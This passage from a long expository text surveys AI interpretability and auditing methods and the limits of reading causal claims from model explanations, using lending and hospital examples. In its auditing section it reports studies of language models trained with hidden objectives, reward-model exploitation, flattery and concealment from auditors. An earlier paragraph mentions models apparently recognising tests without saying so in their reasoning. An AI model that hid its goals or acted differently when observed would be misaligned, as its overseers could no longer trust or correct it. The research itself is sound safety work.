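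Translating activations into text has proved easier than tracing every mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, and the finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

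That training does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as a claim that a passage about a dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

They also tested whether the content of a description influences the output, using the rabbit couplet on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and turned both versions back into activations. Then they added the difference between the two to the model's activations at the end of the first line. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. This result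 puts the description on the second rung for that example, but it doesn't show how well other descriptions would do.

Some descriptions cannot be checked directly. For example, a description may suggest that a model suspects it is being tested when its written reasoning never mentions this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in test conversations than in ordinary use, and became less common when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were tracking something real. Anthropic uses tools of this kind as a basis for monitoring models in use, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a simpler tool that lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They report that it more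 reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but present this result as preliminary.

Other researchers think the larger aim is still within reach. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had found individual neurons (single units of a network) that responded to unrelated things, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily and that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder must first untangle them. Cammarata blames mostly fixable problems in the design of early networks, along with weak research tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one image network were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary design improvements. Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis.

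Recent studies of language models support part of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the same company, Goodfire, conclude that neurons can be described concisely and that their behaviour is predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in an open model from Meta responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

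Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If that holds more widely, researchers could often study networks without an autoencoder. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Even when each neuron is readable, a researcher still has to work out which combination a given answer depends on.

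## Tracing a behaviour to data, labels and training

Karvonen and Marks removed most of a hiring model's preference without learning where it came from. Even a complete account of a mechanism doesn't show what produced it. The lender's one-line model would be the same whether southerners really repay 60% of the time, the southern office recorded late repayments as defaults, or the 0.6 was estimated from only ten borrowers. Retraining the model under changed conditions can help distinguish between these explanations.

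### Changing one ingredient and retraining

An investigator first checks whether the label records the outcome that users care about. For hospitals, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The investigator then checks who is in the sample, who is missing, and whether positive and negative cases came from different places. The inputs also need checking, because developers may have left out something important or included something that stands in for another fact. The checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. They aren't relevant to strokes, but they are signs that a person uses a lot of health care.

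To test whether the data, labels or training procedure caused a behaviour, an investigator can change one of them, keep the others fixed, retrain the model and compare the two models' decisions on the same cases. This can show what caused the behaviour because it intervenes on the training process. Large networks differ a little each time they are trained because their weights start at random values, so the investigator needs to train several copies of each version to check that the change made more difference than chance.

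If the southern office misrecorded a fifth of its repayments, correcting the labels would raise the southern score from 0.6 to 0.75. The lender would then approve everyone, closing the gap between the groups. If the score rests on only ten borrowers, the lender would need to make some loans in the south to learn more. If the labels are right and the sample is large, the next possible cause is a missing input, such as whether the applicant has a steady income.

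| Group | Part of town | Applicants | With steady income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 400 | 300 |
| A | South | 100 | 25 |
| B | North | 200 | 150 |
| B | South | 300 | 75 |

People with a steady income repay 90% of the time and the rest 50%, wherever they live. These rates reproduce the original figures. Three quarters of northerners have a steady income, so 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them repay. Only a quarter of southerners have one, so 60% of them repay. The address therefore predicted repayment only because it was correlated with income. A model trained on both inputs scores people 0.9 or 0.5 according to income, and the address no longer affects the score.

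With the same cutoff of 0.7, the new model approves 325 people in A (65%) and 225 in B (45%), so the gap falls from 40 points to 20. The change gives loans to 100 southerners who were previously refused, 75 of them in B, and denies loans to 150 northerners who were previously approved, 100 of them in A. The lender makes 550 loans instead of 600, but 495 borrowers repay instead of 480.

Leaving out income caused half the gap. The other half remains because 65% of A but only 45% of B have a steady income. The ratio of the approval rates is now 0.69, still below four fifths.

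### The health score that predicted cost

The clearest real success of this approach is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to score patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

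The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside auditors, they also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome the developer had trained it to predict, and data on what later happened to the patients. Without such information, they write, "we can only guess" at the mechanism behind a disparity.

The algorithm did not receive race as an input. Yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7%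 to 46.5%.

The cause was the label the developer had chosen, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year, used as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm predicted those costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor comparing the scores with the recorded costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

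To test how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race as an input, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They tested the models on the third of the data they had kept out of training. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
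|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding illness. The share was still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. That information isn't available when a real prediction is made.

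The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same sample, inputs and training process, but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because only the label had changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity.

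Doctors had corrected little of the racial disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The experiments don't show why Black patients cost less when equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. They cite evidence about the health system that retraining could not have supplied. In a trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

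Checking a label for bias may not require the full dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three kinds of label on a sample of 1,024 patients, chosen to balance the two groups. The sample was 3% of the available data, and the study reports that it was enough to identify the least biased label.

A bad label also changes which inputs a model should have. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health algorithm to study this problem. In the lender example, an extra input can do harm. If the southern office misrecords repayments, the address lets the model learn the office's mistake. Without the address, the model would score everyone 0.72 and approve them all.

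### Shortcuts in medical images

Sometimes the label is right but the training data contains a shortcut, an easier way to predict the label that has no dependable connection with what it means. The snow behind the wolves in the earlier example was a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* lists scanner models, chest drains and rulers among the known cases in medicine.

In the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they learned. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American institution. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the disease.

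The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Counting a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease did not help either. Networks they trained on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, did badly on the original dataset.

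Saliency maps then helped identify what the networks might be using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive. This network clouded the lungs, as the disease does, but it frequently changed the letters too.

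A saliency map can highlight a tag that a model ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues later showed. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image and measuring the change in the output. This change was larger than the change from swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers.

Testing at another hospital would not always catch a shortcut. The networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex to improve its results on both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

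Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before building a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to check whether a specific feature, such as sharpness, could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but the study found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that isn't limited to images.

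Preparing the data can also create a shortcut. Researchers who train networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease commonly remove the skull from brain scans first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the scans: the full scans, the stripped scans, and three two-tone versions of each. After comparing accuracy and heatmaps across the versions, the researchers concluded that removing the skull had introduced a shortcut. A heatmap from one network could not have established this, because there would have been no other preparation to compare it with.

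A 2026 study found a less obvious shortcut in models that predict a tumour's molecular features, or biomarkers, from microscope images. Pathologists would like to use such models instead of paying for laboratory tests. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four kinds of cancer, according to CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories. The models often predicted biomarkers accurately, but frequently did so by relying on correlations between them. If two biomarkers usually occur together, a model that detects one will appear to detect the other.

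A saliency map would help little here, because the model may be using real tumour tissue in both cases. Dividing the patients by the status of the second biomarker reveals more. Dawood and colleagues found that accuracy varied substantially when they considered such related biomarkers. For several biomarkers, the models added only modestly to what a pathologist could already infer from features such as the tumour's grade.

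Newer tools try to automate the search for shortcuts a model may have learned. Doctors may treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, for example, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find 120 internal features that separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A language model then rated how likely each feature was to be spurious, without access to any labels for drains. Researchers therefore do not need to specify the shortcut in advance, but the method still relies on the language model to distinguish real evidence of disease from shortcuts.

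### Which training examples mattered

Large language models learn from more text than anyone can inspect. Training-data attribution tries to estimate which examples influenced an output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the ideal measure as how much the output would change if the model were retrained without a given example. Retraining for every example is infeasible, so most methods estimate the effect with influence functions, an idea from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

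An influence function uses the finished model to estimate how its weights would shift if one example counted slightly less. For an example z and an output f(x), the estimated effect of removing z is

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. ∇L(z) shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on z, and ∇f(x) shows the same for the output. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the average loss changes with the weights.

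We can easily check this with the ten southern borrowers, of whom six repaid (y = 1) and four defaulted (y = 0). The model has a single weight, the southern score s. If the loss is ½(s − y)², training sets s to the average of y, 0.6. The slope of the loss for one borrower is s − y, and both H and ∇f(x) equal 1.

| Records removed | Estimated score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One repayment | 0.6 + (0.6 − 1)/10 = 0.56 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
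| One default | 0.6 + (0.6 − 0)/10 = 0.66 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Two defaults | 0.6 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.72 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| All four defaults | 0.6 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.84 | 6/6 = 1 |

The estimates are close when one record is removed but get worse as more are removed, because the method assumes that each removal has the same small effect. Asking which record caused a decision can also be misleading. In the table, removing any one record leaves the score below the cutoff of 0.7, so no single borrower accounts for the refusal, but removing two defaults would reverse it.

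The main obstacle in large models is the size of H. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways to deal with this. Some methods approximate H, some compress the gradients into fewer numbers, and others track the weights throughout training. Another approach trains many models on random subsets of the data, which avoids the formula but takes far more computation.

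Researchers test attributions in two main ways. They retrain models on random subsets of the training data and check whether the attributions predict the new outputs, or they check whether a method gives the highest ranks to examples known to support an output, such as passages that state a fact the model has learned.

Recent results give reasons for caution about influence estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which these estimates, for language models, corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. It therefore compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on language models' training text did not check that the top-ranked examples had the relevant property. An example might rank highly because it shares some other feature with the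 query. For instance, a passage could rank highly for a question about France's capital because it mentions France, even if it doesn't name Paris.

Different methods can also trace the same output to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company in a copyright dispute might prefer a method that finds the disputed books had little influence.

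These methods can still narrow the search for a cause. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are distinctively useful for explanation, because the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. But influence functions estimate only the effect of changing the weight of existing examples. Ranking the patients in the health algorithm's training data by influence would not reveal that cost was the wrong label, nor would ranking the lender's records reveal that someone should have asked about income.

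### Auditing games

Researchers can plant the cause of a behaviour and then test whether people can trace the behaviour back to it, as Marks and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

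Four teams who knew nothing about this training had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

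This suggests that access matters, but the evidence is weak because only one team lacked it. The search was also easier than many real ones would be, because the training data described the flaws in plain language. If a hiring preference came from faint patterns across millions of ordinary web pages, there might be no document that reveals it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a larger test with an AI investigator. The researchers gave each version of an open model from Meta one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if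 any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated auditing program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used internal access raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which surfaced good evidence on their own did not always help the investigator, which sometimes used them too little, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence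 into the right hypothesis.

These results are compatible with those of the four teams because the tasks differ. Marks and colleagues asked for the cause of a model's behaviour and let three teams search the training data. In *AuditBench*, the investigator had to name only the behaviour and had no training data to search. How a model had learned the behaviour still affected the results. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents, but did much less well on those that had learned from conversations.

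A failed audit can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models based on a smaller open model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven did. The study's method, which retrains a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all seven, but the screening had left only models whose hidden behaviour was already easy to trigger.

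*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the measured rate of a behaviour varied significantly with the pairing of auditor and target models. When GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 each audited DeepSeek V4 Flash, their estimates of how often it complied with harmful requests differed widely. The study suggests trying several auditor models before relying on one model's result.

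## Moving from the model to causes in the world

The methods described so far can help a developer find out what causes a model's outputs, but scientists and officials often want to use them to learn about the thing the model predicts. A biologist might train a network to predict a disease, apply SHAP, and report the inputs with the largest shares as drivers of the disease. In the lending example, a town official might read "Had you lived in the north, you would have been approved" and conclude that moving families north would help them repay their debts. But Afroogh and colleagues point out that "explanation" in XAI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

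People who draw such conclusions usually assume that the model predicts the outcome accurately and that the explanation describes the model faithfully. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that these premises do not establish that the explanation shows how the outcome comes about, even if the model and the explanation are both perfect.

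### What accuracy and faithfulness leave out

Let f be the real process that produces the outcomes, h the trained model, and g the explanation. Oh and Jin write the chain as

f ← h ← g

The explanation g approximates the model h, which in turn approximates f, the process in the world that produces the outcomes. A researcher checks accuracy by comparing the predictions of h with recorded outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing g with h. But a claim about causes concerns the structure of f, meaning which things influence which and what would happen if one of them changed. Neither check uses information about that structure, so neither can show whether the model has got it right.

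More testing sometimes exposes the problem, as it did for the COVID-19 networks. But if sick patients lay differently from healthy ones in every hospital researchers could reach, a model that detects posture would make the same predictions as one that detects disease. Researchers could not then distinguish the two models by testing them on available images. A faithful explanation would show that one model uses posture and the other uses the lungs, but researchers would still need medical knowledge to tell which of these is part of the disease.

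The two models would give different outputs for a sick patient who was lying like a healthy person. Since no such patient appears, a researcher would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require knowledge that the model and its explanation don't provide.

The gap remains even if a model is right about every possible case, because a real process and a model can reach the same outcomes by different steps, as the lender's lookup table and sum do. If a scientist's model happened to match the real mechanism, the scientist would reach a true conclusion by reading its explanation, but only by luck. A model that didn't match would have done just as well on the two checks.

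### Two towns with the same records

The lender's figures show this. As before, people with a steady income repay 90% of the time, and people without one repay 50% of the time. Among northerners, 75% have a steady income, compared with 25% of southerners. Two different sets of causes could produce these figures.

In the first town, the employers who offer steady work are in the north and hire locally. A southerner who moves there gets a northerner's chance of a steady income, so the chance of repaying rises from 60% to 80%.

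In the second town, people find work before they look for a home, and northern landlords prefer tenants with steady incomes. A southerner whom the council moves north keeps the same job, so their chance of repaying stays at 60%.

| | Address affects income | Income affects address |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment in the north and south | 80% and 60% | 80% and 60% |
| Model's scores | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
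| Address's SHAP share for the refused woman (averaging over everyone) | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Approved if in the north | Approved if in the north |
| Gap in approval rates between groups | 40 points | 40 points |
| Repayment by southerners if someone moved them north | 80% | 60% |

Only the last row differs, and it is the one the official needs. A subsidy for moving would work in the first town but have no effect in the second.

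Adding income to the model doesn't help, because the address then stops affecting the score in both towns. An official in the first town could make the opposite mistake and conclude that neighbourhood doesn't matter, even though it is the reason many southerners lack steady work.

A housing lottery could distinguish the two towns. Suppose 200 southerners enter, 100 of them win homes in the north, and the lender gives all 200 a loan. Because the winners are drawn at random, winners and losers start with similar jobs on average. In the first town, about 80 winners and 60 losers would repay, compared with about 60 of each in the second. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the first town's 20-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

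The American government ran a lottery of this kind in the 1990s. The Moving to Opportunity experiment offered randomly selected families in high-poverty housing projects vouchers to move to lower-poverty neighbourhoods. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax data to follow the children. Moving before age 13 raised their college attendance and later earnings, but moving as a teenager had slightly negative effects.

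In *Do Neighborhoods Affect the Credit Market Decisions of Low-Income Borrowers?*, Miller and Soo (2021) studied the same families' credit. People whose families had to move to the lowest-poverty areas when they were young children later had higher credit scores. Miller and Soo also found fewer overdue debts among people who moved as adults, but only if their vouchers let them choose any neighbourhood. So where people live can affect how they manage debt, but the effect depends on their age when they move and the terms of the move. A credit model trained on current addresses has no information about either.

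### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of an accurate model can suggest a possible cause for researchers to investigate. Other philosophers think this is enough to make even opaque models useful to science.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is meant to represent, rather than opacity. One example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. The simulation showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had done so. Years later, empirical studies found limited evidence that preferences are a cause of segregation in real cities.

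Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin, and doctors can learn from it because extensive research already links the appearance of moles to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It can suggest correlations worth studying, but its predictions may partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its creators took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which the theory doesn't cover.

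Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar case for counterfactual explanations. If a search for counterfactuals finds that a higher income would improve someone's credit score, the score really would improve, because the model sets it. But losing weight might lower a patient's predicted risk of diabetes without changing the real risk. The result can still suggest an experiment. If the search often paired weight loss with an absence of sleep apnoea, researchers could test whether excess weight matters mainly in people who also have sleep apnoea. Zednik and Boelsen see most promise in studying systems such as the brain and the climate, which have too many variables for traditional causal methods. *Put it to the Test* likewise argues that explanation methods can contribute to genuine scientific understanding when used as part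 of a suitable research process.

A search for new antibiotics shows how this can work. Felix Wong and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2023) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, they used an explanation method to look for a small part of the molecule that the network would still score highly on its own. Each part amounted to a hypothesis that compounds containing it would kill bacteria.

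The team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The compounds that worked were more common in the classes the explanations had picked out. One class was effective against bacteria that resist standard antibiotics and reduced infections in mice. The explanations had narrowed the search, but the evidence that the compounds kill bacteria came from interventions, such as adding them to cultures and giving them to infected mice.

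Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan still claims too much for these models. A model fitted to real data already has an empirical link to the world, so the missing knowledge is about the causal mechanism behind the patterns it has found. This is true of the lender, whose records leave little doubt that southerners default more often but don't show which town it is in.

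### What supports a causal claim

A randomised trial, such as the housing lottery, gives the most direct evidence because chance decides who gets the treatment. When researchers can't run one, an accident sometimes provides similar evidence. If a burst pipe made some southern streets uninhabitable and the council rehoused those residents in the north, researchers could compare them with people from neighbouring streets. This natural experiment would be convincing only if the pipe's route was unrelated to residents' incomes and the damage itself didn't affect their finances.

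Researchers who have only ordinary records can adjust for confounders, but they must first decide which variables those are. They do this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the second town, income influences both address and repayment, so it is a confounder. Across the whole town, 55% of people have a steady income. Using the adjustment formula given earlier, the repayment rate if everyone lived in the north would be

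0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 50% = 72%

It would also be 72% if everyone lived in the south, so the estimated effect of address is zero, which is correct. The same calculation gives the wrong answer in the first town, where income is a step on the path from address to repayment. Adjusting for income there removes the effect the analyst is trying to measure, so the analyst should compare the unadjusted rates, which differ by 20 points. The records are identical in both towns, so the analyst has to use the graph to decide whether to adjust.

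Machine learning can help with the estimation once someone has supplied the graph. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, explains why an ordinary predictive model is not enough. It relates the outcome to all the inputs at once, but ignores how the other inputs affect the treatment. Double machine learning uses two equations:

y = θT + g(X) + E₁

T = m(X) + E₂

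Here y is the outcome, T the treatment, X the confounders, and E₁ and E₂ the variation they leave unexplained. The analyst wants to estimate θ, the effect of the treatment. One model predicts the treatment from the confounders, and another predicts the outcome from them. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the real value, then checks, on data the two models have not seen, whether people with more treatment than predicted also have a higher outcome than predicted.

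In the second town, the first model would give people with a steady income an 82% chance of living in the north, and the second model would give them a 90% chance of repaying. They do repay 90% of the time, whether they live in the north or the south. People without a steady income also repay at their predicted rate in both areas, so θ is zero.

Buijsman describes a study by Cao and colleagues (2022) that used this method to find out whether chemical dispersants help break down oil spills. In their causal graph, dispersant affects the number and productivity of cells in the water, which in turn affect the breakdown of the oil. They estimated that adding dispersant slowed the breakdown in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water. If the graph is right, this estimate describes how dispersant affects the oil itself, not only how a model makes its predictions.

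Some algorithms try to learn the graph itself from data. With only two variables, tests for correlation can't show which causes the other. With three or more, an algorithm can look for pairs that stop being correlated once it holds another variable fixed. In the lender's records, group A has more people with steady incomes than group B, but the difference disappears within each part of town. The algorithm would therefore remove any direct arrow between group and income. If we also specify that moving house cannot change someone's group, it would draw arrows from group to address and from address to income, as in the first town.

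Yet the second town has the same records. There, group affects both income and address, and the difference within each part of town disappears only because the numbers happen to balance. Northern landlords house 92% of the steady earners in A and 67% of those in B, and slightly different percentages would not have balanced. The algorithm assumes that such coincidences don't occur. This assumption about the world is often reasonable, but no one can confirm it from the records.

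Other algorithms score many candidate graphs and choose the one that fits best. They always return a complete graph, but it may be wrong. Buijsman reports that one neural-network method found a particular true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and drew it backwards in 35.

### Training a model on a causal graph

Supplying a graph before training can change what an explanation shows. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) simulated a factory and trained models to predict the energy each production batch used. The number of workers had no effect on energy use, but it was correlated with batch size, which did affect it. When a model received every variable, SHAP ranked the number of workers third in importance, after batch size and productivity.

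Zapata Gonzalez then trained models that followed the causal graph, so the model for energy received only the direct causes of energy. The number of workers no longer appeared in the explanation. The table shows the effect on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. The last column gives their errors in predicting what would happen if the factory set every batch to 300 units.

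| Model | Trained on | Error on new batches | Error after setting batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | All variables | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| XGBoost | Causal graph | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Symbolic regression | All variables | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Symbolic regression | Causal graph | 0.1% | 0.3% |

XGBoost's accuracy on ordinary test data did not reveal that one version relied on a variable with no effect. The difference appeared only when Zapata Gonzalez changed the batch size. On four other simulated datasets, graph-based models had a much smaller advantage, and the best one's errors were about 7% smaller than those of the best ordinary model.

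The number of workers dropped out as a factor because the graph excluded it, not because training showed that it had no effect. Zapata Gonzalez had written the equations for the factory and so knew the right graph. A real manufacturer would have to build one from expert knowledge or data, and could not fully verify it. The study didn't test what happens when the graph is wrong.

Oh and Jin address the objection that a causally constrained model like this one escapes their argument. They grant that its explanation can describe the world, but the explanation only repeats the causal structure that someone assumed when building the model. The graph also fixes only which variables feed into which, so the model can still compute each step in a way that matches nothing in the factory.

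### How often people overstate causes

Researchers often use causal language without evidence of this kind. In *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, reviewers rated how strongly articles in 18 leading health journals implied that one thing caused another. The wording implied it strongly in 18.7% of abstracts and moderately in another 33.2%. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a language model trained to detect causal claims and found them in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions.

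Isch, Dörr and colleagues examined almost 200,000 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which record people at a single point in time. Causal language appeared in 46% of them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (October 2026). The Computational Social Science Lab's *Narrative License* reports that the share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

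These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies define causal language differently. *Causal Language in Observational Studies*, for instance, counts "may increase" as correlational. Causal wording can also be justified by a natural experiment or careful adjustment. But in experiments that the Computational Social Science Lab describes, people were more likely to believe a finding was causal when the abstract used causal phrasing, though clearly labelling the study's design weakened the effect.

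AI summaries can add to the problem. The lab found that language models often dropped hedges and strengthened causal claims, and could change a summary to suit the user's beliefs. With certain prompts, however, the models' summaries overstated causes less often than the original abstracts did.

Explanations of AI predictions can mislead people in the same way. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) report two experiments with 364 people in total. They asked participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some participants learned only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

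People who read the explanations recommended such changes more strongly, even though they didn't consider the factors any better at predicting salary. The exceptions in the first experiment were getting an advanced degree and changing sector, which people already tended to recommend. The overall effect was fairly small, and in the second experiment a short warning removed most of it. When participants read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not the causes of higher salaries, their recommendations were about as strong as those of people who had seen only the prediction. A lender could add a similar warning to the letter it sends the refused woman, so that she doesn't take a statement about its model as a reason to move house.

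## Judging claims that a model perceives causation

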